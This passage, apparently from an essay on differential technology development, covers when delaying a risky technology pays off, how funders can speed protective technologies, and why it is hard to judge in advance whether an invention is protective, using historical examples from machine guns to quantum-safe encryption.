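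Better protection makes waiting worthwhile even when people learn less by waiting. In the earlier example, if protective work during the first period cut the chance of harm from 20 to 10 percent, a release in the second period would have an expected value of 3 if nobody had learned the truth, and waiting would be worth 3 + 6*q*. Waiting would then beat releasing now if *q* were above 0.5, instead of 0.75. If the work cut the chance of harm below about 6 percent, waiting would be better even if people learned nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo include this effect in an extension of their model, and assume that harms become harder to reduce as the technology grows.

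Funders can speed up some technologies a lot. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number sold, so ten doublings cut the price by about 89 percent. Early subsidies helped those doublings happen sooner. A protective technology also needs fewer supporters than a ban. The unilateralist's curse is an advantage here, because one willing funder may be enough to start a useful vaccine programme.

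The approach requires people to judge in advance which technologies are protective, and they have sometimes judged very badly. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it to design a stealth bomber.

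Sandberg thinks such judgements are easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects. Quantum computers meet the first condition, because a powerful enough one could break most encryption in common use. Researchers have designed replacements before anyone has built such a machine, and they didn't need to predict how quantum computers would change society over the next century to do so.

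Even a technology with an obvious protective purpose can be dual-use. Some scientists make viruses more transmissible to learn which ones might cause a pandemic, and a laboratory accident could start one. A defence against nuclear missiles might save cities, but it might also lead a rival to build more missiles or to fear a first strike. Funders of a protective technology therefore have to consider how other people will respond to it, which is much harder to foresee than whether it will work.

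General-purpose technologies are the hardest to class as protective or dangerous because, as Sandberg notes, their effects are unpredictable and often mix good and bad. A funder in 1900 could not sensibly have put electricity in either class, but could have paid for better fuses and insulation, since people already knew that faulty wiring caused fires. The same funder could not have prepared for code-breaking machines or guided missiles, because engineers could not start on defences until someone could describe what these inventions would do.
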